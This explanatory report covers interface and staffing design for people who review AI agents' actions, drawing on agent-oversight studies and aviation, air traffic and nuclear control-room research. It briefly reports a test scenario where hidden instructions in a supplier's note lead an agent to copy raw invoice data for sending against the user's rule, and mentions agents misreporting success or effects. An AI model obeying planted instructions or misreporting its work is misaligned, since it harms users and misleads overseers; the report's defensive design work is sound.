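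Based on the interviews, one simple improvement would be a screen that marks what has changed since the last review. When a developer asks an agent to fix a fault, the agent may also change something unrelated, so the developer has to read everything again. With the changes marked, the developer could skip that rereading without having to trust a summary.

Some reviewers also skim permission requests. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about these requests for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% believed they read them carefully. A third skimmed them, 31.8% checked the file name, and 25.2% looked at the command or the title. Designers should therefore put the most important fact in the title, where someone in a hurry will see it.

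### Is the screen built around the agent?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that current design "centers the agent". On this view, agents report their processing on their own terms, and a person has to work out what is going on from a fast stream of reasoning, tools and plans. Developers measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as separate.

Many traces and prompts make it hard for reviewers to see what they need to judge an item. A trace lists the agent's steps in order, even if the reviewer first wants to know what changed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The prompt looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run anything inside that script.

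Designers can change such displays. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) rearranged the trace of a research agent into separate views of its activity, time, files and commands. Eight people answered questions about what the agent had done. With these views, they averaged 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% on the agent's standard dashboard, though one very low dashboard score widened the accuracy gap. They also found the work less demanding with the new views, even though both screens offered the same kinds of information.

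Participants could look up the answers to the questions, such as how long a step took or which files the agent produced. They didn't have to judge whether the agent had done the job properly, a task on which the redesign by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made little difference. A clearer layout may therefore help reviewers find facts more than it helps them judge the agent's work.

The argument is also weaker against some existing tools, such as the several coding agents that show a file edit as a comparison of the old and new text, which suits a human reader well. A screen built around the person still has to show some of the agent's process, since participants struggled when it was missing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* doesn't measure how common agent-centred screens are, but its criticism seems fair for raw traces and command prompts. The remedy is probably to start from the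 reviewer's question and keep the agent's steps one click away.

### An approval card for a database change

Suppose a faulty import has copied 1,240 existing customers of an online shop, so each has two records. The head of sales asks an agent to remove the copies. The agent prepares a command and the reviewer sees this card:

> **Run a database command?**
>
> `DELETE FROM customers WHERE created_on = '2026-11-24'`
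>
> Reason: cleaning up duplicate records as requested
>
> Allow / Deny

The command deletes every customer record created on 24 November, which includes the copies but also the records of anyone who signed up that day. A reviewer who understands the command might suspect this, but she can't see whether it affects nobody or thousands of people. The stated reason is true and makes the request look harmless.

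An improved card would have the title "Delete 1,312 customer records" and these entries:

| Entry | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Requested task | "Remove the duplicate customer records from this morning's import" (head of sales, 09:40) |
| Exact effect | Deletes 1,312 customer records and 31 linked orders from the live database |
| Match with the task | 1,240 records came from the import; 72 did not |
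| Reversibility | Only partly reversible: the last backup, at 02:00, lacks 65 of the 72 other records |
| Evidence | Links to the 72 records, the import log and the full command; counts taken from the database at 10:52 |
| Time left | Request expires at 11:30; if nobody answers, the agent deletes nothing |
| Choices | Approve; edit; reject this command; stop the task |

The reviewer can now see the problem without reading the command. She opens two of the 72 records, finds that they belong to new customers, and edits the command to cover only records from the import. The card then shows 1,240 records and no orders. After she approves the command, the system reports how many records it deleted and raises an alert if the number isn't 1,240.

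Without the entry on timing, a busy reviewer might assume that the request is urgent. In this example she can safely leave it for later, because waiting only means that some duplicates remain a little longer.

Other guidance supports parts of this design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a summary in plain language, a colour that shows how easily someone can undo the action, and a "Modify" button. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests naming the recovery mechanism as well. That would help here because "backup available" would be true but would mislead the reviewer about the 65 newest customers.

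The counts on the card must come from software that queries the database, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may also misdescribe the effect of its action. Each kind of action needs its own check, which is fairly easy to build for a deletion and much harder for an unfamiliar script. For such a script, the card should show "effect unknown".

Hossain and colleagues tested cards with increasing amounts of information on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that the request breaks the user's rule.

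| What the card showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

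Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Putting the effect into one statement may have helped further, but the difference could be due to chance. The statement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the statement. The volunteers also saw far more unsafe requests than a real reviewer would, so the percentages won't carry over to reviews where unsafe requests are rare.

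A small team has to plan for the extra time the better card takes. At the median times, 100 requests take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the fullest card. If the team can't spare that time, it could use the full card only for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly matches human decisions to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

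### Summaries written by AI

An AI system can summarize an hour of agent activity in a paragraph, which saves time for a team with a queue. But the summary may leave out the step that went wrong or repeat the agent's mistaken report of success. If the summary is fluent, automation bias makes the reviewer less likely to check what the agent actually did. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues compared an agent's work with its own explanation and concluded that it "did the right thing based on what it said".

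Summaries can still be worth using. Suppose 100 outputs arrive, 10 of them are wrong, and a reviewer has 200 minutes. Reading a full record takes 5 minutes, so she can read 40 at random, which contain 4 of the errors on average. If she recognises 70% of the errors she sees, she catches 2.8. Reading a summary takes 2 minutes, so she can read all 100. If the summaries hide 40% of the errors, 6 remain visible, and at the same 70% rate she catches 4.2.

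She does better with summaries as long as they hide less than 60% of the errors. With 500 minutes, she could read every full record and catch 7 errors, so summaries would be the worse choice. Which format is better therefore depends on staffing, but even a large team can't find an error that is missing from everything it reads. The team's random checks should use the full records, even for items whose summaries show no problems.

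A summary is safer if software builds it from records of what happened. Hossain and colleagues base their effect statements on monitoring software that records the agent's actual commands and traces which files went into which, without using the agent's description. In a separate test of 120 unsafe requests, the software flagged 107, missed 7 and reported 6 as unknown. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have coped with the 7 misses. Hossain and colleagues call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries.

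They also want every claim in a summary to link to its evidence, and every gap in the evidence to be marked. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used one symbol for requirements that the evidence contradicted and another for requirements where the agent had found nothing. In the aquarium task, a note such as "youth price not found; estimated" would have shown participants where to look.

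### When people redo the work

People also take cues from the screen about what their job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had experience marking student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

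Most reviewers started by re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and some felt useless or unsupported. One psychologist explained that the answers looked like an exam paper and brought back old habits. On reflection, the groups preferred to concentrate on part of the pile, such as answers with no marks or full marks, unusual answers, and answers from students just below the pass mark.

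They then designed their own screens on paper. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers. Two left out the accept and reject buttons for each test and used a single button to finish the task, because a button beside every answer encourages people to judge every answer. A single button makes sense when the team intends to check a sample. It would be a bad idea for payments or deletions that each need approval, and it would leave no record of which answers someone had looked at.

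Some groups wanted a friendlier AI system, with a human-like chatbot or a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may increase bias. Nobody tested whether the paper designs helped people find more marking errors.

### What a better interface could not fix

In a later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months following eight tutors at work on a university statistics course. The tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with their exercises. Each tutor read at least five of its anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how it should have behaved.

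The tutors could manage the workload, but they found the task repetitive and doubted that it mattered. In week 9 the researchers added ways for tutors to filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' feedback once to change the assistant's instructions.

The tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. The study had only eight people and about three weeks of use, too little to show whether the changes improved the assistant or helped people detect its mistakes. The filter could even lead people to leave duller conversations unread.

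The tutors still couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect, because there was no regular process for passing it back to the assistant. Their reviews therefore lacked the last step, confirming the effect. To supply that step, someone would have had to use the feedback and then show the tutors what had changed. A message such as "Thank you, feedback received" wouldn't have been enough.

The tutors also did not agree on what a good answer was. One tutor noticed having criticised something in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. The sharing page helped tutors discuss such cases, and a screen could show them where they disagree. But someone with authority over the course has to settle questions such as how much of a solution the assistant may give away, or the standard will depend on which tutor opens the conversation.

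## Adapting displays and duties to the people on duty

An approval card can look the same whoever is on duty, but how the rest of a review desk should be set up depends on how many people share it. HSE's *Control room design* states that a control-room layout should work under both high and low staffing, and warns that a room well designed for four operators is dangerous with three. It does not specify how to design for both.

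Four reviewers might each have a screen that shows a quarter of the agents. If one reviewer goes home ill, that quarter keeps running with nobody watching it, and the other three screens show no sign of the gap.

A designer can prepare for staff shortages by defining staffing modes in advance. Each mode specifies the displays, duties and system permissions for a given number of reviewers, so those still on duty don't have to work out a new arrangement while the queue grows.

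### A desk for four, with six, two or nobody

Suppose an online shop runs 32 AI agents in four groups of eight. One group looks for customer accounts that criminals have taken over and locks them. The others pay suppliers, issue refunds and order stock. Each agent sends one review request an hour, and each request takes 5 minutes. Two people must separately approve the permanent closure of an account. The shop designed its review tool for four people, and these are its staffing modes (all the figures are invented):

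| On duty | Who owns which agents | Main screen | Alerts that remain | Agents that may run | What stops | Who gets a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Four people own a group each; one covers breaks; one checks a random sample | Overview, own group, shared queue | All, each sent to one owner | 32 | Nothing | Nobody |
| Four | One group each | Overview, own group, shared queue | All, each sent to one owner | 32 | Nothing | Nobody |
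| Two | One owns account security, the other payments | Same layout, with stopped groups in grey | All from running agents; key alerts from stopped ones | 12 | Refunds, stock orders and two agents in each remaining group | On-call reviewer |
| One | Account security | Same layout, with three groups in grey | All from running agents; key alerts from stopped ones | 4 | Everything else, including account closures | On-call reviewer and duty manager |
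| None | Duty manager, who may keep agents stopped but not restart them | "No reviewer on duty", at the desk and on the manager's phone | Key alerts, by phone | 0 | All agents; simple software still locks suspicious accounts | Duty manager, then each on-call reviewer in turn |

A reviewer who owns a group watches its agents, answers their alerts and decides when to restart them. Routine requests go into a queue that everyone on duty shares. With four reviewers, the shared queue keeps the average wait at 1.4 minutes.

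The limit on the number of agents falls faster than the number of reviewers because a smaller team needs more spare time. The average wait is 1.7 minutes with two reviewers and 12 agents, and 2.5 minutes with one reviewer and four agents. These figures leave out alerts and second approvals, so the real limits should be somewhat lower.

The shop has to decide which agents keep running. If it pauses low-priority agents first, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends, it should set priority by how much harm stopping each agent would cause. The agent that issues refunds can pause until morning because customers can wait, but the agent that handles account takeovers should keep running because a thief will keep spending. Pausing or refusing halfway through a task can also do harm, so an agent that is replacing a stock order should finish the replacement or restore the old order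 before it pauses.

The six-person mode doesn't allow more agents than the four-person mode. Six people could review more requests, but the two extra people may be there only for the afternoon, and when they leave, the shop would have to stop the additional agents. A company should test each row before relying on it, as NuScale did before it cut its planned crew from six to three.

### Counting the people who can act

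The software must determine which row applies from who is actually present. The rota lists only who should be there, and a login shows only that someone was there earlier. People working from home also can't see when a colleague is away, as they could in a control room.

Airlines face a demanding version of this problem because aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA, the European aviation regulator, commissioned a study of the risks. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) considers how the aircraft would detect that the lone pilot could no longer fly. It cites a 1971 simulator experiment in which one pilot pretended to become subtly incapacitated. The other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice, with a range of 30 seconds to 4 minutes.

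The study found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacity. Software can monitor activity at the controls, but a pilot may have nothing to do for long stretches while cruising. Rutten and colleagues therefore suggest that the aircraft may need to prompt the pilot for a response from time to time, as "dead man's" devices do on trains. Cabin crew checking every 15 minutes would arrive too late for a sudden collapse and might not notice a pilot who was only confused.

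A review desk could count someone as present if she has taken a named seat, has no other duty, and has used the tool or answered a prompt in the past few minutes. The tool must detect an absence early enough for someone else to intervene. Suppose a payment becomes final after 15 minutes. If the tool sends a prompt after 5 minutes without activity and allows one minute for an answer, it may take 6 minutes to discover that a reviewer has collapsed, which leaves 9 for someone else to take over. An alert that nobody acknowledges within two minutes should go to another person without waiting for the prompt.

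Answering a prompt shows only that a reviewer is awake enough to click. In one of the EASA project's simulator experiments, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Reviewers should be able to mark themselves as unfit or available only for emergencies, and managers shouldn't penalise them for it. The count of people on duty also has to be separate for each skill, because two people who can't assess a hijacked account are no help to the account security group.

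### Changing mode before someone is overwhelmed

A team can have enough people on duty and still divide the work among them in the wrong way. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. One controller in the tower was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes. The tower could split this work between two people, and Homendy (2026) explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that enough staff were available to do so that night.

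The controller had between 7 and 12 aircraft to handle in the 20 minutes before the collision. He later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" about 10 to 15 minutes before it. He had thought about asking to split the positions but didn't because a helicopter left the area, and he said he would have asked if two more had arrived. About 90 seconds before the collision, the number rose to 12. With separate positions, one controller would have had seven aeroplanes and another five helicopters.

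The supervisor could have split the positions without being asked. He told investigators he hadn't needed to because the tower had only one helicopter at a time. The records show there were five at once. He had been supervising for more than two hours without a break. The tower closely enforced breaks for controllers, but the rules didn't cover supervisors.

The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, listed the workload of the combined positions among the causes. It also blamed failures to evaluate the helicopter routes and too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. A second controller might have warned the helicopter crew earlier and more clearly, but nobody can know whether that would have prevented the collision.

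The case is a reason for a review desk not to wait for an overloaded person to ask for help. The tower's procedures gave no guidance on when to ask, and the supervisor had no tool for judging the risk. The online shop could set a rule that the desk moves to a lower mode when a reviewer leaves or when the oldest request has waited 8 minutes. An 8-minute wait would then stop some agents even with four people at their desks.

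The rule should take effect early. In another of the EASA project's experiments, a passenger fell ill while one pilot was flying alone. Pilots who expected the situation to get worse and woke their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited. Help also takes time to become useful. Rutten and colleagues cite research in which people's thinking was impaired for up to 35 minutes after they woke. An on-call reviewer who answers the phone at 3 am may be logged in within five minutes but still not be ready to decide on a difficult case. If the company allows itself two hours below minimum staffing after a sudden absence, as American reactor operators may, the on-call reviewer will spend part of that time waking up and catching up.

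Someone should also record why the mode changed. In June 2024, the Washington tower stopped requiring staff to note why they combined positions, and investigators couldn't find out why staff had combined them earlier on the day of the accident. A log would show a manager, for example, that the desk runs in two-person mode every Friday afternoon, which is a staffing problem that changing the display can't fix.

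### Passing on the open items

A change of mode moves work from one person to another, and items can get lost in the handover. In the procedure that Rutten and colleagues describe, both pilots review the aircraft's state, what they expect during the rest period, and what to do if something goes wrong. One pilot then rests. When that pilot returns, they learn what has happened, and the two agree who will do what.

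The study found few problems when pilots returned from rest as planned, though it had few participants. After an interrupted rest, crews found it difficult to work as a team again, partly because one pilot had just woken up and had lost track of the flight. The experimenters hadn't given crews a briefing procedure, so a good one might have helped. But an emergency briefing also adds work for the pilot who is already busy.

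Software can handle part of a handover at a review desk. When one of the four reviewers has to leave, the tool could list her unfinished items with a line on each, such as "Account locked at 14:05; customer phoned, identity not confirmed; decide by 15:00." Each item stays in her name until a colleague accepts it, so that no item is left without an owner. If she leaves without warning, the tool assigns her items to a person named in advance and alerts that person.

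A returning reviewer can read a summary of the past few hours before she speaks to anyone, as Rutten and colleagues suggest for a pilot who has just woken. A fixed waiting period before she may make decisions is less realistic, because most pilots in the experiments found one hard to follow, especially when the captain was the one who had been asleep. The shop could give a newly woken reviewer routine requests first and keep the account closures for someone who has been awake longer.

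Returning to four-person mode needs as much care as leaving it. Twenty agents restart when the desk goes from two reviewers to four. If each has saved up one request, 100 minutes of work arrive at once. Together, the four reviewers have about 80 spare minutes an hour, so they would need about 75 minutes to catch up. Restarting five agents at a time would spread the work out.

The desk should also go up a mode more slowly than it goes down. When a reviewer leaves, the software can immediately prevent agents from starting new tasks. It can wait until she has been back for ten minutes and accepted her items before it allows more agents to run. Otherwise a short coffee break could change the mode twice in five minutes.

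### When one person does two jobs

Merging two roles means fewer people are needed and sometimes reduces effort too. Some controllers at the Washington tower preferred the combined position because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague and felt they had a better picture of the traffic. They also said a second controller provides another pair of eyes and focuses entirely on the helicopters.

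Arigi and Eitrheim (2024), in *Staffing in Small Modular Reactors*, studied how a smaller team affects that extra monitoring. They recruited 20 licensed operators from American and Swedish nuclear plants and split them into four crews of two and four crews of three. Each crew ran six simulated reactors from one control room in Norway. The crews could organise themselves as they liked, and the scenarios became harder during the test.

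Members of a pair usually took three reactors each, and members of a crew of three took two each. At first, one member of a pair would carry out an action while the other checked it. Crews of three did the same and used the third person to watch all six reactors. When several reactors needed attention, the pairs gave up checking every action, while the larger crews mostly kept their checks by postponing work. In one scenario, a reactor's power began to rise abnormally. Every crew of three spotted this on the shared overview within seconds, but the pairs didn't notice for at least a few minutes.

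The two groups nevertheless rated their workload about the same. The pairs may have kept their work bearable by dropping the checks and the general watch. If so, their ratings did not reflect the work they had dropped. Busy reviewers may likewise check less without noticing.

Eight crews are too few for firm conclusions, and the workload measure was a single rating from 1 to 10. None of the operators had run several reactors before. The researchers tested the pairs first, and the first two crews trained in a classroom without the simulator, which may have put the pairs at a disadvantage.

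Smaller crews sometimes do better than larger ones. Arigi and Eitrheim describe a study from 2000 in which crews of four did better than crews of three in a conventional control room. In a simulated plant with more advanced safety features, crews of two did better than crews of four, despite a higher workload. The researchers attributed these results to the design of the two control rooms, which suited different crews. This supports designing each mode for its own team size, since a screen designed for four people may not suit two.

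A mode that merges roles should also list the duties that stop. The assistant controller in Washington was writing down what the helicopters were doing when the collision warning sounded. The NTSB concluded that she should have been watching the aircraft in the air and could have written this down later. In the online shop, the lone reviewer could stop both sampling finished work and writing weekly notes. In the two-person mode, one reviewer should always be explicitly assigned the overview, and the two could swap every half hour.

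### The missing second opinion

Merging roles can also remove an independent check. In the experiment with the ill passenger, one pilot flying alone made a mistake when choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only when the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. The first pilot might have missed the mistake even after rechecking the choice, because people often repeat their mistakes when they check their own work.

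Rutten and colleagues concluded that no one can currently show that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two. Their main concerns were the lost cross-check, the detection of an incapacitated pilot and the effects of waking up on the resting pilot. These findings come from EASA's contractors and are not the regulator's official position. They also don't prove that flying with one pilot at the controls is unsafe, because the manufacturers hadn't shared details of the systems that might make up for the missing pilot. Lone pilots in one experiment rated their workload as comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

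Software can replace the second person for some predictable checks, such as whether a supplier's bank details match the contract, but it is a weaker substitute when the decision depends on judgment. The online shop therefore holds account closures when only one reviewer is on duty. The delay does little harm, because a locked account can stay locked until morning. The tool also has to stop the lone reviewer from approving the closure twice, once under her own name and once under an absent colleague's login.

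### When extra reviewers don't help

Adding people creates different problems. Two reviewers may open the same request and waste five minutes, or one may approve it while the other is still looking for a reason to refuse. A tool can prevent this by showing a reviewer's name on a request as soon as they open it, and it can release the request if they do nothing for a while. Talking is less reliable. The reactor crews usually spoke less when the work became complicated, and some operators then made wrong assumptions about who was doing what.

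People may also relax because they expect a colleague to catch what they miss. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues tested whether working in pairs protects people from automation bias. In the experiment, described in Skitka's NASA report *Automation*, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs on a simplified flying task. A computer aid prompted them when a gauge or a point on the map needed a response, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

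On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If two people watched independently, both would be expected to miss the same event only about 0.6 times out of six.

The task may have understated what a second person can contribute, because only one member of each pair could press the buttons and the other also had multiplication problems to do. But in practice, a second reviewer often has other work too. In a parallel study with professional pilots, the bias also appeared in two-person crews, although that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

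The experiment also tested two remedies. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference. Training people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, reports that the training didn't help them notice events the aid had missed. A banner telling a lone reviewer to "check carefully" is therefore unlikely to make up for the absence of a colleague.

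In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), pairs who shared a monitoring task did better when each person's work was visible. Psychologists call the tendency to try less hard in a group social loafing. People who expected only a team score made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's. When team members expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as well as the solo participants, and each pair found more failures than one person did.

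The online shop can apply this to account closures. Each reviewer decides without seeing the other's answer, and the tool records both, so a manager can later tell each of them how many seeded test items they caught. The fifth and sixth reviewers are probably most useful doing separate jobs, such as covering breaks and sampling finished work. If they only watch their colleagues work, everyone may check a little less.

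### How much should the screen change?

A tool could rearrange itself whenever the mode changes. A lone reviewer would get one large queue instead of four panels, without having to move windows around when she is busiest. Automatic changes also work when somebody has collapsed and can't press a button.

The drawback is that reviewers learn where things are on a screen, and rearranging it during a shortage takes away that familiarity when they have least time to search. Rutten and colleagues make a similar point about aircraft that steer themselves away from a collision, where an unexpected manoeuvre can surprise a lone pilot and interrupt what they were doing.

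People can also lose track of which mode the desk is in. Suppose a reviewer goes to lunch while the refund agents are stopped. While she is away, two colleagues arrive and the desk returns to its four-person mode, which restarts the agents. If she then sees a refund alert, she may assume it is old and ignore it because she thinks the agents are still stopped.

None of the experiments described here compared a changing layout with a stable one, so choosing between them is a matter of judgment. The safest compromise is probably to let the software change permissions and reroute work automatically but keep the layout fixed. The overview, the stop button and the name of the mode stay in the same places, and a stopped group turns grey but remains visible. Colours keep their meanings, and an unanswered request has the same default in every mode. Any item a reviewer has open stays open when the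 mode changes.

Even a setup that makes modes easy to change can have a drawback, as the Washington tower shows. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that the tower kept separate radio frequencies for helicopters and aeroplanes when one controller handled both. This made it easier to split the positions again, but helicopter crews and airline pilots couldn't hear each other's transmissions. A review tool that keeps four separate queues in the background has a similar advantage and risk, so the lone reviewer needs to see if the same supplier appears in two of them.

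Having fewer modes also makes confusion less likely, but a missing mode can leave reviewers underused. The shop's table has no row for three reviewers. If the desk drops to the two-person mode whenever one of the four is absent, only 12 agents may run, although three people could handle 24 with an average wait of 2.2 minutes. One absence is likely to be the most common shortage, so the shop should probably add that row. It doesn't need a row for five, since the fifth person can cover breaks.

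The name of the mode should describe what is different. "Two reviewers: refunds and stock orders stopped" is longer than "Mode C", but a reviewer just back from lunch can understand it without looking anything up.

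## Testing the design with the fewest reviewers

A company that designs a staffing mode for two reviewers is predicting that two people can do the work. It can estimate on paper whether they can keep up with the queue, but it has to watch two people work to find out whether they notice a fault, hand over an item and stop an agent in time. NuScale tested its control room this way twice, first with six operators and then with three.

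### Six operators, then three

According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, NuScale opened a control room simulator in 2012 with a workstation for each of the twelve reactors. In August 2016, two six-person crews each worked through three scenarios that the company had designed to be as demanding as possible. In one, several safety systems failed and the crew had to add water to prevent damage to a reactor core. Another disturbed several reactors at once. In the third, the automatic controls failed more widely than the engineers thought possible, but the scenario covered many smaller failures that could happen.

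Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff watched one of the two weeks. According to the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, the operators completed every task, and in one event they noticed a reactor's rising power within seconds.

These results encouraged NuScale to try a crew half the size. In May 2019, two crews of three each ran three scenarios, for six trials in total. The company had published the old scenarios, so it wrote new ones and had a computer pick the first set of events at random from a list of demanding tasks. Only 3 of the 20 events in the test had come up in training. The observers included an independent one who wasn't responsible for the design.

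The six participants had already taken part in a broader test of the control room in 2018, for which they had 260 hours of classes and 120 hours in the simulator. Three of them worked for NuScale. The company says it chose people by availability and location, without considering their earlier performance.

| Measure | Result with three operators |
|---|---|
| Tasks with a time limit | All completed in time, in all six trials |
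| Other tasks | One administrative task left unfinished in one trial |
| Average workload, from 0 to 100 | 10 to 28, depending on the operator's role and the trial |
| Highest workload score | 80 |
| Situation awareness | 90% to 100%, with an average of 97% |

The workload scores come from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate six aspects of a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. The simplest version, which NuScale used in 2019, averages the six ratings. People use such scales differently, and one operator in the 2016 test gave consistently higher ratings than the others. NuScale therefore looked mainly for unusual rises in the ratings and followed them up with questions.

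A supervisor gave the score of 80, for frustration, in a scenario that NuScale had designed to add stress by making it impossible for the crew to save the reactor core. The low averages are reassuring, but people can also keep their workload low by dropping part of the job, as the two-person crews in Arigi and Eitrheim's experiment may have done. The record of completed tasks is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone felt.

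The three-person crews also practised on the 2016 scenarios, which allows a rough comparison. The crews of six had taken 12 and 14 minutes to add the water, and the crews of three took 10 and 15, out of the 56 minutes available. Crew size made little difference to this task, which one operator can do alone, but the company had also improved the displays and procedures in between.

### What made three enough

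The NRC accepted the three-person crew in May 2021, largely because the reactor needs no operator action in the accidents it is designed to withstand and only two simple actions in much rarer events. NuScale argued that a larger crew would not improve the chances of success, since one operator can carry out either action.

The smaller crew also lost its shift technical advisor, a role the NRC required at plants after the Three Mile Island accident so that someone with engineering expertise could give the crew an independent view in an emergency. NuScale identified 27 tasks among the advisor's duties. The supervisor was already responsible for 17 of them, 8 concerned the emergency plan, and 2 were administrative notifications that could wait.

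In a large reactor, the advisor regularly reads several instruments to check that the most important safety functions are working. NuScale's displays check these functions continuously and link any problem to the right procedure. But the displays can't provide an independent opinion on the supervisor's decisions, so the NRC relied on the crew's second senior operator for one.

In *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed that three operators were enough, but recommended adding an independent engineering expert during the first start-up, until the plant had some experience of running several reactors. It warned that operators might become over-confident in the computerised controls, and asked for drills in which the controls fail partially and confusingly as well as completely.

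The three operators were tested on the assumption that other people would fight fires, direct refuelling and call outside agencies in an emergency. Even so, NRC staff who reviewed the recordings saw the supervisor heavily involved in phone calls in some trials. A plant that gives the crew any of these duties must work out the effect on their workload before using the plan.

### What the six trials left open

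The NRC staff also noticed that all three operators were in the control room throughout every scenario. The staffing plan allows one of them to be elsewhere on site, so the test never covered the smallest team that could be in the control room when an emergency starts.

NuScale replied that starting with one person outside the room would mainly have tested whether the others could call them back. The NRC accepted this because two people would still be in the room, one person can perform either of the two important actions, and there is plenty of time. This argument is reasonable for a reactor that can stay safe without intervention, but weak for a review desk where a fraudulent payment becomes final after 15 minutes. If the plan allows someone to be away, the test should include a run without them.

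Six trials are also very few. By the same reasoning as for random checks, a crew that fails in 39% of such emergencies still has about a 5% chance of six successes in a row (0.61⁶). Six trials without a failure therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 39%:

Highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Here *n* is the number of trials, all of them successful. The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but the same two crews ran all six. If success depends mostly on who is in the crew, *n* is closer to two and the limit is 78%.

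This doesn't mean the crews were likely to fail. They finished with time to spare, which is stronger evidence than just passing, and the plant's design is evidence too. But the test alone could not have shown that three operators were safe, and a company without such a design should be more cautious about relying on a few successful drills.

### A test for a two-person desk

The online shop with 32 agents could test its two-person mode in a similar way. It would need a copy of the review tool connected to a pretend bank and made-up customers, so that approving a fraud does no real harm. Two reviewers from the regular rota would then handle the usual requests from 12 agents.

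Twenty minutes into the test, criminals take over dozens of customer accounts and a supplier's bank details change, all over the next ten minutes. While the alerts are arriving, the tester calls one reviewer away by phone without telling her colleague. The tool may take 6 minutes to detect her absence, and it stops eight of the agents only after that. Until then, her colleague has the load that the shop planned for two people.

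Other runs should contain different problems. In one, part of the overview freezes and shows two running agents as stopped, a case that follows the advisory committee's advice on partial failures. In another, a payment becomes final before anyone could have acted, and the tester watches whether the reviewer reports it and prevents the next one.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and recovery. The shop could set these criteria before the first run:

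| Measure | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Detection | The reviewers notice every planted fraud |
| Quality of intervention | They stop the affected payments and agents and leave the others running |
| Time | They act within 75% of the time limit, or about 11 of the 15 minutes |
| Mental load | No pass mark, but the tester asks about any sharp rise in the NASA score |
| Recovery | Every open item has an owner within 10 minutes of the absence |

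The 75% figure comes from NuScale, which applied it to the task of adding water. The margin allows for reviewers who are more tired or less prepared than those in the test. The tester can also pause a run and ask reviewers which agents are stopped, why an account is locked and what will happen if nobody answers the oldest request. Checking their answers against the log gives the shop its own measure of situation awareness.

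Someone outside the team should approve the criteria and decide in advance what happens after a failure. Otherwise, people who want the smaller team to work can find a reason to dismiss a bad run. For example, the shop could decide that if any planted fraud gets through, it will not run with two reviewers until it has changed the design and passed every scenario again with new faults.

A live trial also needs conditions for stopping. For the first month, a third reviewer could sit with the pair and step in only to prevent harm. If the third reviewer steps in once, or if the oldest request waits more than 8 minutes twice in one shift, the shop stops the trial and goes back to four reviewers.

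The shop's four reviewers can form six pairs. If each pair has one successful run, the highest plausible failure rate is again 39%, and bringing it below 10% would take 29 successful runs. By then the reviewers would be very familiar with the test. A few hard runs are therefore best used to find faults in the design, while measurements from daily work give a better estimate of how often reviewers miss something.

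### Seeded test items

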